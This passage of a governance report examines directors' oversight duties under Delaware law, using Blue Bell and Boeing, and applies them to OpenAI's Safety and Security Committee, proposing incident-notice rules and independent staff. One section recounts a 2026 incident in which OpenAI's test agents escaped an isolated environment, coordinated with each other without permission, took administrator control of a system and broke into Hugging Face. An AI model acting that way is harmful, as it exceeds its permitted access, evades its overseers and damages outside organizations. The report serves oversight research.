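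Allen defended the high bar by arguing that it probably benefits shareholders, since qualified people are more willing to serve on boards when they do not risk financial ruin over an employee's crime. This argument is weaker when outsiders bear most of the harm, because they gain much less from a company's ability to recruit good directors.

### Blue Bell: test results that stopped at management

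Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products in April 2015 after listeria bacteria made eight customers ill, three of whom died. The owner of twenty-nine shares in the parent company sued the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit (Slights, 2018), and the Delaware Supreme Court revived it (Strine, 2019). The case had not reached trial, so both courts took the shareholder's factual claims as true. Many of those claims rested on the board's own minutes.

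Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Inspectors had been finding problems such as dripping condensation and poor hand-washing since 2009. Their reports and the test results went to management, led by the chief executive, Paul Kruse. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject and did not require managers to pass on safety reports. Directors did hear good news in September 2014, when the head of operations told them that a recent sanitation audit "went well".

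On 19 February 2015, six days after Texas officials notified Blue Bell of contaminated samples, the board met without discussing listeria. The problem first appears in the minutes of 25 February, two days after the company began a limited recall. A month later, after health authorities had linked the company's products to infections in Kansas, the board passed a resolution supporting Kruse and his managers.

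The two judges disagreed about what counts as a reporting system. Slights pointed to Blue Bell's sanitation manuals, its outside laboratory and management's regular reports to the board on operations. He concluded that the shareholder's real complaint was that these controls had worked badly. Strine replied that they were management's controls and that nothing obliged managers to tell the board what they found. For a company that sold only ice cream, he wrote, food safety was "essential and mission critical". A court could therefore infer bad faith if the board had made no effort to stay informed about it.

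Blue Bell's directors lacked information that would have taken little time or money to get. The laboratory reports already existed, so the board needed only a standing instruction to forward them and an hour each quarter to discuss them. The outbreak, by contrast, forced Blue Bell to lay off more than a third of its workers and borrow from an investor, who received the right to buy 42 percent of the company and to appoint a director with a third of the board's votes.

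It is less certain that these directors would have acted on the reports. Several belonged to the Kruse family or had spent their careers at Blue Bell, and Slights notes that another had written the company's history and a biography of Kruse's father. In February 2016 the board voted to separate the posts of chairman and chief executive, both held by Kruse. He threatened to resign as chief executive, and the board reversed its decision, with only two directors opposed. Like OpenAI's directors in 2023, they gave way when losing an executive looked too damaging.

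The suit was settled in 2020, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. That year the company pleaded guilty to shipping contaminated food and agreed to pay $19.35 million. The most relevant reform came in 2015, when Blue Bell agreed with health authorities in Texas and Oklahoma to hire an independent microbiologist and to notify the states of suspected listeria. This brought in expertise and information from outside management, but the notices went to regulators, not the board.

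### Boeing: a board that waited for management's account

Boeing's directors could afford any adviser they wanted. Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery allowed the shareholders' claims against the directors to proceed. As in the Blue Bell case, the ruling rested on allegations that had not been tested at trial.

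According to Zurn's opinion in *In re Boeing*, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board did not discuss safety regularly, and employees with safety concerns had no established way to reach it. The shareholders could therefore argue that the board had no reporting system for the company's most important risk.

The plaintiffs could also point to the first crash as a red flag. The directors accepted the assurances of the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, that the plane was safe, and they treated the crash largely as a publicity and litigation problem. Their first conference call about it was optional. In February 2019 they decided to put off any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs, and the second plane crashed the next month. Zurn found that the allegations satisfied both parts of the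 test.

Boeing's board had no committee to oversee safety and got its information only from management. In November 2018 it could have hired an independent engineer to find out whether one faulty sensor could crash the plane. American regulators eventually grounded the 737 MAX for twenty months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

Boeing's board created a permanent committee on aerospace safety in 2019. In 2021 the directors settled the suit for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. The new director and the ombudsperson gave the board some of the expertise and independent information it had lacked.

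These changes did not make Boeing's factories safe. In January 2024, more than four years after the board set up its safety committee, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place.

### Relying on officers and experts

Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the corporation's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and someone acting for the corporation chose the expert with reasonable care.

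Some rule like this is necessary because no director can check everything personally. But it also protects directors who read a quarterly safety summary and ask no questions, because they have a reporting system and have relied on it. The law usually protects directors even when management deceives them. Strine cites a 2007 case in which a claim failed although management had deliberately kept information from the audit committee. If Altman misled OpenAI's directors about safety processes, as Toner said, the law would probably have excused them for not knowing, though it would not have helped them find out.

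The rule can even discourage directors from seeking information. A board that hires its own expert may receive an alarming report, which it then must not ignore because the report is a red flag, a duty it might never have faced if it had accepted management's summary. But evidence that directors sought information is also their best defense, as it was for AmSouth's board.

The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of the transport company Trans Union approved its sale after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. He had not properly studied the price, and they had not asked how he arrived at it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk did not count as a report the directors could rely on. Directors also cannot rely in good faith on a report they have reason to doubt.

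The engineers who test OpenAI's models work for OpenAI Group, so they are not officers or employees of the OpenAI Foundation. Foundation directors who rely on them might have to treat them as outside experts, and a court could then ask whether anyone had selected them with care on the charity's behalf. A court might instead treat the two organizations as one enterprise and ignore which of them employs the engineers.

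### Rights to inspect the records

Section 220 of the same law gives directors a broad right to examine their corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. Stockholders have a narrower right and must show a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. Delaware's judges urge stockholders to use this right before suing. The Blue Bell stockholder did so, and the board minutes he obtained supported his claim that directors had hardly discussed food safety.

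Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. They can now generally see only formal documents, such as the charter, financial statements, board minutes and materials the board received for its decisions. If a company has not kept minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent. To obtain anything else, a stockholder must show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. The Blue Bell suit would probably survive this change. Boeing's shareholders also used internal emails, which would now be much harder to get.

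After the Boeing ruling, the corporate law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) stressed the importance of documenting safety oversight in records that a company can give to stockholders. Formal records matter even more under the amended law. Good minutes can show that a committee received a safety report but may not show whether anyone understood it.

These rules give the OpenAI Foundation an uneven right to information. As a stockholder in OpenAI Group, it can demand records, but mostly those that OpenAI Group's board has already seen. Directors who sit on both boards have a director's broader right to OpenAI Group's records. The SSC's Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are only observers on OpenAI Group's board, so section 220 does not give them that right.

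### When the parent is a charity

The duty to monitor can extend to a subsidiary. The directors in *Marchand* governed a holding company that owned 69.6 percent of the partnership that made the ice cream, along with the general partner that managed it. Slights treated the whole group as one enterprise, and Strine agreed. AmSouth's directors were also sued over what happened at a subsidiary, although they won.

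OpenAI's structure before 2025 closely resembled Blue Bell's. Under OpenAI's current, looser structure, a court might decide that OpenAI Group's own board should do most of the monitoring. But the court would have good reason to leave some of that duty with the Foundation's directors, because the SSC can halt a release and the company's conduct is central to the charity's mission.

A defendant could object that failing to prevent harm differs from failing to prevent lawbreaking. Delaware's courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that turned out badly. Strine cites failed claims, including one over the billions of dollars Citigroup lost on subprime mortgages. Food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety laws, but the laws on AI models are newer and less detailed, so a disastrous release might break none of them. The best reply is that a charity's purpose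 is itself a legal obligation. If the Foundation's directors made no effort to learn whether the company they control was serving that purpose, they would be neglecting that obligation. No Delaware court has yet tested this argument.

### Who can sue a charity's directors

A shareholder with twenty-nine shares brought the Blue Bell case, but charities have no shareholders. Some have members who can bring similar suits. Donors usually cannot sue over a completed gift unless they kept some right in it. Musk got to trial but lost because he had waited too long to sue. California lets individual directors of a charity sue over breaches of its charitable trust, but that rule was written for charities incorporated in California, so an OpenAI director might not be able to use it.

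Creditors can sometimes sue a charity's directors when it goes bankrupt. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a $2.25 million award against directors and officers of the Lemington Home, a nonprofit nursing home in Pittsburgh. The directors had kept its administrator in her post although they knew she was working only part-time. The case, decided under Pennsylvania law, shows that a court can hold a charity's directors liable for poor supervision. But the creditors sued after the home had failed, which is too late to protect the people a charity serves.

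OpenAI Group's shareholders can bring derivative suits against its directors, but they would be suing over harm to the company, and many of them profit when it releases products quickly. Shareholders of an unlisted PBC must together own at least 2 percent of its shares to enforce its duty to balance profit with its public purpose. The Foundation easily meets this threshold, but most of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would have to decide whether to sue themselves.

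The Blue Bell case suggests how a court would view such a decision. Slights had considered former finance chief W.J. Rankin impartial, partly because Rankin had once voted against Kruse over the chairman's post. Strine disagreed, reasoning that suing someone is a much more serious step than voting against them. Rankin owed his career to the Kruse family, and his vote decided whether the claim against management could go ahead.

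Enforcement therefore falls largely to attorneys general. They sue on the public's behalf, so they do not have to show that a board is too conflicted to act. They can also demand documents that a stockholder could not get, and they can negotiate conditions without a trial, as California and Delaware did with OpenAI. But if the board has not collected the facts, an attorney general may find little until the harm is public.

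### What the law leaves to the board

Strine writes that a board's duty is to "try". It must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for learning about the organization's central risks, and then monitor that system. He writes that directors have "great discretion" over its design and may fit it to their company's resources. He also observes that claims usually fail when a board can point to a relevant committee, regular reports on the risk or the use of outside monitors.

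These cases don't require the committee to have its own staff, a budget or a member who understands the subject. AmSouth's nineteen compliance specialists worked for the bank rather than the board. The main exception is in financial reporting, where the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act entitles the audit committees of listed companies to advisers and the money to pay them. The Foundation already has a committee that reviews safety, so its directors could probably defeat a claim that they had no reporting system at all, whether two people or twenty helped the committee.

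A contract can require more than this general duty does. Investors in Blue Bell's partnership sued separately over the listeria outbreak, and their agreement required the general partner to use its "best efforts" to follow sound industry practice. Slights let their contract claim proceed, although he dismissed the fiduciary claim against the directors over essentially the same conduct. A contractual promise to give an overseer a certain number of staff or a fixed budget would be even easier to enforce, because a court could check whether the company had provided them.

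## Information the board must receive and be able to seek

Delaware law requires directors to try to learn about their organization's central risks but lets them decide how. Directors who do not run a company can learn about it in four ways: managers can send them regular reports; a rule can require the company to notify them of certain events; they can demand documents, system access and staff interviews; and employees can contact them without going through management. Regular reports are the only one of these that the published agreements clearly secure for OpenAI's safety committee.

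### How each kind of access works and fails

Regular reports suit anything management already measures, such as test results, staffing and progress on earlier promises. They take little of a director's time, and a series of them can reveal a slow decline. But managers decide what to include. Blue Bell's directors heard that a sanitation audit had gone well but not that tests had found listeria. Managers also cannot report what nobody has told them, and a quarterly report may arrive three months after the event.

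An automatic notice rule lists in advance the events that managers must report to the board and sets a deadline for reporting them, so managers don't decide which news is worth a director's time. If OpenAI had required notice before every public release, its managers would have had to tell the directors about ChatGPT before the launch, however minor the managers thought it was.

A rule that lists the events the board must be told about fails when something happens that nobody foresaw, or when the people who see an event don't realize it is on the list. Someone who wants to avoid trouble can also record a serious event as a minor one. If the list is so long that part-time directors receive forty alerts a week, they will stop reading them. Directors may also want fewer alerts because a court could treat each one as a red flag. A short list for immediate notice, with a monthly log of everything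 else, would keep the burden manageable.

A right to demand evidence lets directors check what managers tell them. A director who reads that a model passed its safety tests can ask for the raw results and talk to the engineer who ran the tests. But it is hard to know what to ask for. Requests also take time and skill, and they can signal distrust, which is partly why OpenAI's directors questioned so few people in 2023.

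Wider access adds some risk to trade secrets, as companies object, and an AI company's research methods are very valuable. But the duty of loyalty already forbids directors to misuse what they learn, and the company can have them read the most sensitive material on its premises instead of sending copies. A safety committee also seldom needs the secrets themselves. To judge an incident, it needs to know what a model did and who let it continue, not how the company trained it.

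Employees know things that managers have missed or would rather not pass on. Murati's complaint that Altman told different people opposite things could hardly have reached the board any other way. But employees see only part of the company, and they may have grievances or fear for their jobs. Their reports therefore work best when the board also has a right to demand evidence, so that directors can use a report to decide which documents to request and then check whether it is true.

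### What OpenAI's published terms provide

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. The chair also receives whatever the company regularly shares with that board, and anything else it shares with them about AI safety and security. This access is broad, but if management doesn't tell OpenAI Group's board about an incident, this clause gives the chair no right to hear of it. The memorandum does not list any events that the company must report to the SSC.

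The memorandum comes closer to describing a right to demand evidence in its account of the Support and Services Agreement, an unpublished contract that requires the company to help the Foundation without charge. The Foundation can ask for access to OpenAI's research, models and employees when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Read generously, the agreement could allow the SSC to interview an engineer or test a model itself.

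But the clause reads as a promise of help rather than a power to investigate, and it does not mention incident records. The whole Foundation board holds the deciding vote, and most of its members also serve the company. The contract and the September 2024 board resolution defining the SSC's authority may be more explicit, but OpenAI has published neither.

Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that the SSC had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. Kolter reported no resistance from the company. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee can get information, but it concerns models that the company wanted to release. Management needs the committee's approval at that point, so it has every reason to answer.

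The memorandum also required OpenAI to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, within a year of the restructuring. It gives this director no right to attend OpenAI Group's meetings or receive its papers, which could have defeated the purpose of the rule. If a director who sat on both boards had left OpenAI Group's board to meet the requirement, that director would have become more independent but lost the right to inspect the company's records and receive its board papers. The director would then have had only the Foundation's own records and whatever Kolter passed on.

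The OpenAI Foundation avoided this by making Paul Christiano an observer on OpenAI Group's board, and his seat on the SSC gives him a second route to safety information. But he is an observer by OpenAI's choice, and the memorandum does not stop OpenAI from withdrawing the role or refusing it to his successor. The memorandum guarantees access to committee meetings and board papers only to the chair. If Kolter, the chair, left or fell ill, the SSC would lose its only guaranteed source of information until the Foundation named a replacement. Extending the chair's rights to every director who serves only on the Foundation's board would solve this with almost no added burden.

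### What people at OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet. The models ran as agents, meaning they pursued a task by themselves over many steps. They got out of the environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. The dates below come from a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI published on 26 August.

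| Date in 2026 | What happened and who knew |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file. More agents soon join in, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices this and also sees an agent using the messages. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test whose agents are passing messages. On-call staff advise that stopping the test "was not required". |
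| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and they take it offline. The leaders of the response do not know of the messages or see why they matter. |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the software flaw to the service's developer, JFrog. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not notice. |
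| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert prompts an investigation. A week after the attack, OpenAI realizes that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The break-in came more than six weeks after the sightings in late May, two weeks after responders traced the activity on 27 June, and six days after OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July.

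OpenAI largely accepts this. It wrote that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident, and that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals should have led to an earlier response. The mention of hindsight is fair, because by 7 July staff had repaired the fault they knew about and had reason to think they had dealt with the problem.

The important facts were inside the company but had not reached the people making the decisions. A team saw the messages in May and on-call responders saw them in June, but the leaders of the July response did not know about them or understand their importance. An honest report from those leaders to the board in June could still have left out the problem.

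### What the safety committee knew

OpenAI involved the SSC within days of the public disclosure. SecurityBrief Asia's coverage of the disclosure reports that OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on stricter controls over its systems. On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's review was taking place "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee heard before then, including whether anyone told it about the sightings in May, the alert in June or the compromise discovered on 5 July, or consulted it before the tests resumed. The technical report describes teams reporting regularly to "executive leadership" during the response, and it mentions the SSC in a general account of how OpenAI oversees safety. JFrog heard about the flaw in its software within a day, but outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC heard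 about it that quickly. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the SSC informed and what the SSC had done in response.

An outside investigation did not settle the question because it had a different purpose. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process. OpenAI set the range of dates and could remove non-public information before publication, although the investigators reported no important unexplained omissions.

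In an inquiry, the SSC could ask questions that METR's investigation left out, such as whom the team told in May and who approved the restart. But directors could not read all the files themselves. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

Earlier notice to the SSC might have helped. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the SSC would not have come across it in a release review. If OpenAI had been required to report the compromise of an internal system to the SSC, the committee would have known on 5 July, two days before the tests resumed. A director could then have had someone ask every research team whether it had seen anything similar, and might have learned of the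 May messages.

Notifying the SSC might also have changed nothing. Staff could have assured it in good faith that they had fixed the fault, and part-time directors might have had no basis for disagreeing. The SSC's published terms let it require precautions and halt a release, but they do not mention stopping an internal test, so it is unclear whether the committee could have ordered that.

OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No board could act that quickly, and engineers are the right people to make that decision. But OpenAI's description of its new escalation protocol covers teams inside the company and does not mention notice to the SSC. Once an engineer has confirmed a serious alert, forwarding it to the committee would take only minutes.

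### Employees as a source, and the letter of October 2026

Employees had information about these problems that the committee could have used. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Someone on the team that saw the messages in May could have told the SSC if staff had known of a channel for reaching it and trusted that channel. The California memorandum does not require one. OpenAI may have internal hotlines, but one run by management does not give the committee an independent source of information.

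Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three told the SSC and two advisory groups that the way OpenAI had handled their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

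OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

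The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given this access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes of doing so. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's next model to the press.

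Neither side has published conclusive evidence. OpenAI may be unable to describe a leak without repeating it, and people who have lost their jobs have reason to present their conduct favorably. But a company can use a broad confidentiality rule to get rid of staff it finds inconvenient. The SSC is well placed to find out which happened here, because it could examine the company's findings in confidence. It also has good reason to, since two of the three had worked on an investigation it was overseeing.

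Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A committee that can halt releases should not have to rely on the company to decide what it learns. Yet the three researchers wrote to the SSC only after they had lost their jobs, in a public letter. Balesni's earlier discussions with board members did not protect him. If those discussions went as the letter describes, he had relied on informal support for work that needed written permission.

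The people who wrote the letter are hardly neutral, and they offer no survey to support their warning about fear among staff. But even justified dismissals can silence other employees. An employee who cannot tell which conversations led to the dismissals may avoid all of them, including conversations with the SSC. The letter also raised the concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far. METR is one of four outside groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November.

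A usable reporting channel to the SSC would need a written rule that telling the committee about a safety matter never breaches confidentiality. Whoever receives the reports should not answer to the company's management. The company should also tell the SSC before it disciplines anyone who has used the channel or worked on an investigation the committee oversees. The committee would not be able to veto the discipline, so management could still dismiss an employee who leaked to a newspaper.

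Board access to incident notes would reduce candor somewhat, because engineers who expect directors to read the notes may write less in them or settle problems in conversation. Similarly, METR's investigators wrote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The SSC can limit the loss of candor by staying out of everyday discussions and by asking what happened rather than who made the mistake. Automatic notices also help, because engineers who send them are following a rule rather than informing on a manager.

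### Events that should trigger notice

No published agreement lists the events that OpenAI must report to the SSC. The list below is this report's own proposal. It is based partly on behavior that OpenAI plans to escalate internally, such as attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents.

Notices would go to every member of the SSC. The deadline would run from when any employee confirms the event, so a debate among managers about its severity could not delay the notice. Half a page would be enough to explain what happened, what staff have stopped and who decided that anything else could continue.

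| Event | Deadline for notice | When it would have applied in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a network, account or system that it has no permission to use | 24 hours | Late May |
| Agents that should be isolated from each other communicate | 24 hours | Late May |
| A model gains administrator-level control of a company system | 24 hours | 5 July |
| Staff decide not to stop a test or training run after any of these events | The same day | 27 June |
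| Staff plan to restart a run that they stopped because of such an event | Before the restart | 7 July |
| The company reports a safety or security incident to a supplier, customer or regulator | At the same time | 6 July |
| Evidence emerges that a model has entered or damaged another organization's systems | Immediately | 20 July |
| Staff discover that safety monitoring does not cover an activity involving the most capable models | One week | When investigators found that monitors of the models' reasoning had not run on these tests |
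| The head of a safety team resigns | One week, with an offer to speak to the SSC | July, days before the attack |
| The company plans to discipline someone who contacted the SSC or worked on an investigation it oversees | Before the decision takes effect | Around 1 October |

Several of these events happened close together, so one notice could have covered more than one. The committee would have received fewer than ten notices between late May and the end of July, which part-time directors could have read in an hour or two. Alarms that prove false within a day could go into the monthly log. The list would still miss failures that nobody has thought of, so the SSC would need to revise it after each incident and let employees report concerns not on it.

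## Staff and lawyers who answer to the board

A director can read a half-page incident notice in a few minutes, but finding out whether the company has really fixed the problem may take days of interviews and log review. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called it "unrealistic" to expect part-time directors alone to use the SSC's powers effectively over a company with thousands of employees. It asked the Foundation to give the committee full-time staff and consulting experts. How much those staff and experts help depends on whom they answer to.

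### How far a part-time committee's hours go

If five directors each give a safety committee 16 hours a month, together they supply 80 hours, or half of one full-time post. The figures are hypothetical, because OpenAI does not publish how many hours the SSC's members work.

The table estimates what the committee's main tasks would take. The figure for an incident is based on the size and length of METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. The figure for a safety framework (a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks) assumes half an hour for each of the 65 criteria used to grade twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The other figures are guesses.

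| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly meeting | Five directors each spend two hours in the meeting and four on the papers | 30 |
| Review of a release | One person reads the test reports and questions engineers for a week | 40 |
| Review of an incident | Three people work six eight-hour days | 144 |
| Review of the safety framework | One person spends half an hour on each of 65 criteria | 32.5 |
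| Total if everything falls in one month | | 246.5 |

In such a month the directors would need three times the hours they have. One full-time employee would add 160 hours and bring the total to 240, which is almost enough.

Over a whole year, the committee would have enough hours if major models were released at the 2024 pace. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses data from that year to put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, with one incident and one framework review, the committee would need about 670 of its 960 hours. If the company released a model every month, the committee would need just over 1,000.

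By this estimate, a diligent committee has almost enough hours to manage without staff, but its members can't save them up for when they are needed. A professor or a bank's chief executive cannot clear six days at a day's notice to deal with an incident. The estimate also leaves little time for checks that the company did not prompt, or for confirming that managers did what they promised months earlier. Full-time staff are most useful for these checks and follow-ups.

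AI agents could take over some of the reading, but a committee that used OpenAI's models to check OpenAI would still need someone who could tell when the answers were wrong.

### Four questions about whose staff they are

People can report freely on a company if it has no way to reward or punish them for what they report. Four questions bring out most of the ways it could:

- Who hires them? A manager who picks the staff can pick people who are unlikely to cause trouble.
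- Who pays them? Pay in company shares gives an analyst a personal interest in a quick release.
- Who can dismiss them? An employee who may lose a job over a report will write it more cautiously.
- Where do their careers go next? Someone who hopes to join the company in two years has a reason to please it now.

The last question is easy to overlook because its answer does not appear in contracts or organization charts. The table applies all four questions to the people who might help a nonprofit board.

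| Staff | Who hires them | Who pays them | Who can dismiss them | Likely next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees lent by the company | The company | The company | The company | Their old department |
| The company's safety teams | Management | The company, partly in shares | Management | A senior post there or at a rival |
| Internal auditors | A head of audit who reports to the company's board | The company | The head of audit, whom the board should protect | Another department or another company's audit team |
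| A secretariat employed by the nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | Government, research, philanthropy or the company |

Employees on loan from the company know where the files are and already have permission to read them. Under the Support and Services Agreement, OpenAI Group must provide the Foundation with these employees free of charge. They can find documents and explain systems well, but they are a poor choice to judge the managers who will decide their next promotion. The SSC could reduce this problem by choosing the employees itself for a fixed term, and by barring the company from recalling them or setting their bonuses during it.

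The company's own safety teams do most of the safety work, and no small outside office could replace them. Some have considerable standing. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent, the highest mark in that category, for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities. But the group makes its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, and managers can reorganize such teams.

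*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that strong research leaders for each kind of risk all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk. That may be sensible, but neither account mentions the SSC having any part in the decision. The committee depends on these staff for most of what it reads.

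A secretariat is a small permanent office that prepares a board's meetings, follows up on its decisions and investigates on its behalf. If the nonprofit employs the secretariat's staff, the company has much less influence over them. But they will know less about the company than insiders do, so they will need a firm right of access to it.

At OpenAI, employment by the nonprofit would also give oversight staff only limited independence from the company, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board too. An investigator whom the full Foundation board could dismiss would answer mostly to people with duties to the company. It would be safer for the SSC, or its members who serve only the Foundation, to hire and dismiss the oversight staff.

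Staff careers are harder to separate from the company. Several of the Foundation's early hires came from OpenAI, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the Foundation's work on AI resilience, and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, a director of operations who was an early member of OpenAI. Such ties are no great problem for someone who gives grants for medical research, but oversight staff should have to sell any shares in the company and wait a year or two before taking a job there. These rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates, since many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for a developer or would like to.

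### Why the board needs its own lawyers

A company's lawyers owe their loyalty to the company, but a charity that borrows them may need advice on questions where its interests differ from the company's. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, might have to decide whether a safety concern justifies halting a profitable release, whether the company has supplied the staff it promised, or whether to give up the powers of the Class N stock before a stock market listing.

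In March 2026 OpenAI advertised for a lawyer to advise the nonprofit while working in the company's legal department. The advertisement, *Associate General Counsel, Non-Profit* (2026), describes the lawyer as the nonprofit's "primary legal advisor" on tax, governance and fiduciary matters. The lawyer would also advise on conflicts of interest and on dealings between the nonprofit and the company, including shared support services. The salary was $347,000 to $385,000 plus equity. OpenAI could dismiss the lawyer at will and adjust the pay based on the company's results.

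The company would therefore control the hiring, pay and dismissal of the charity's main legal adviser. In an ordinary corporate group, it would hardly matter which company employed the lawyers, because a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have much the same interests. OpenAI's structure exists because a charity's interests may differ from those of its company. A lawyer in this post could have to advise the charity on the contract under which the lawyer's own employer supplies the charity's staff.

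The advertisement does not show whether OpenAI filled the post or whether the Foundation's board also uses an outside law firm. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI whether the nonprofit board has its own counsel. Under the restructuring agreements, directors who serve on both boards get their yearly training on the duties of each role from the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel.

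OpenAI lists preparing board and committee meetings, minutes and resolutions among the tasks of its corporate lawyers. This routine work matters because whoever does it can influence what directors discuss through the agenda, and decides through the minutes what a judge or an attorney general will later read. If company lawyers also do this work for the SSC, they keep the records of a committee meant to check their employer.

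A lawyer who worked only for the Foundation could tell directors how far their powers go before they need to use them. If an internal test went wrong, for example, the SSC's members should not have to ask the company's lawyers whether they may stop it. Such a lawyer could interview employees in confidence, warn directors with two roles when to leave the room, and advise on what the board may publish. Separate counsel would also help keep legal advice confidential, because when one lawyer represents two organizations jointly, neither can usually withhold that lawyer's advice from the other in a lawsuit between them.

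The fourth question can apply to an outside firm too. OpenAI Group can offer a law firm far more work than the Foundation can, so a firm that hopes to win some of that work may soften its advice to the board. The board could require its firm to refuse work from the company for a few years. The Foundation can still use a lawyer borrowed from the company for grant contracts and tax returns, where the two have little to disagree about.

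### Internal audit

Large companies commonly have an internal audit team that checks management and reports to the board. Its work goes well beyond the accounts. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains the team's role through the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the teams that build and sell the product, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who support and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in operations and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

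Schuett says a board needs two kinds of report, one from the head of risk on how large a risk is and one from the head of audit on how far the board can trust that estimate. For example, a report telling an SSC member that a model scored below a danger threshold is the first kind. The second kind might show that the test was too easy, or that the people who ran it had also built the model and hoped to release it.

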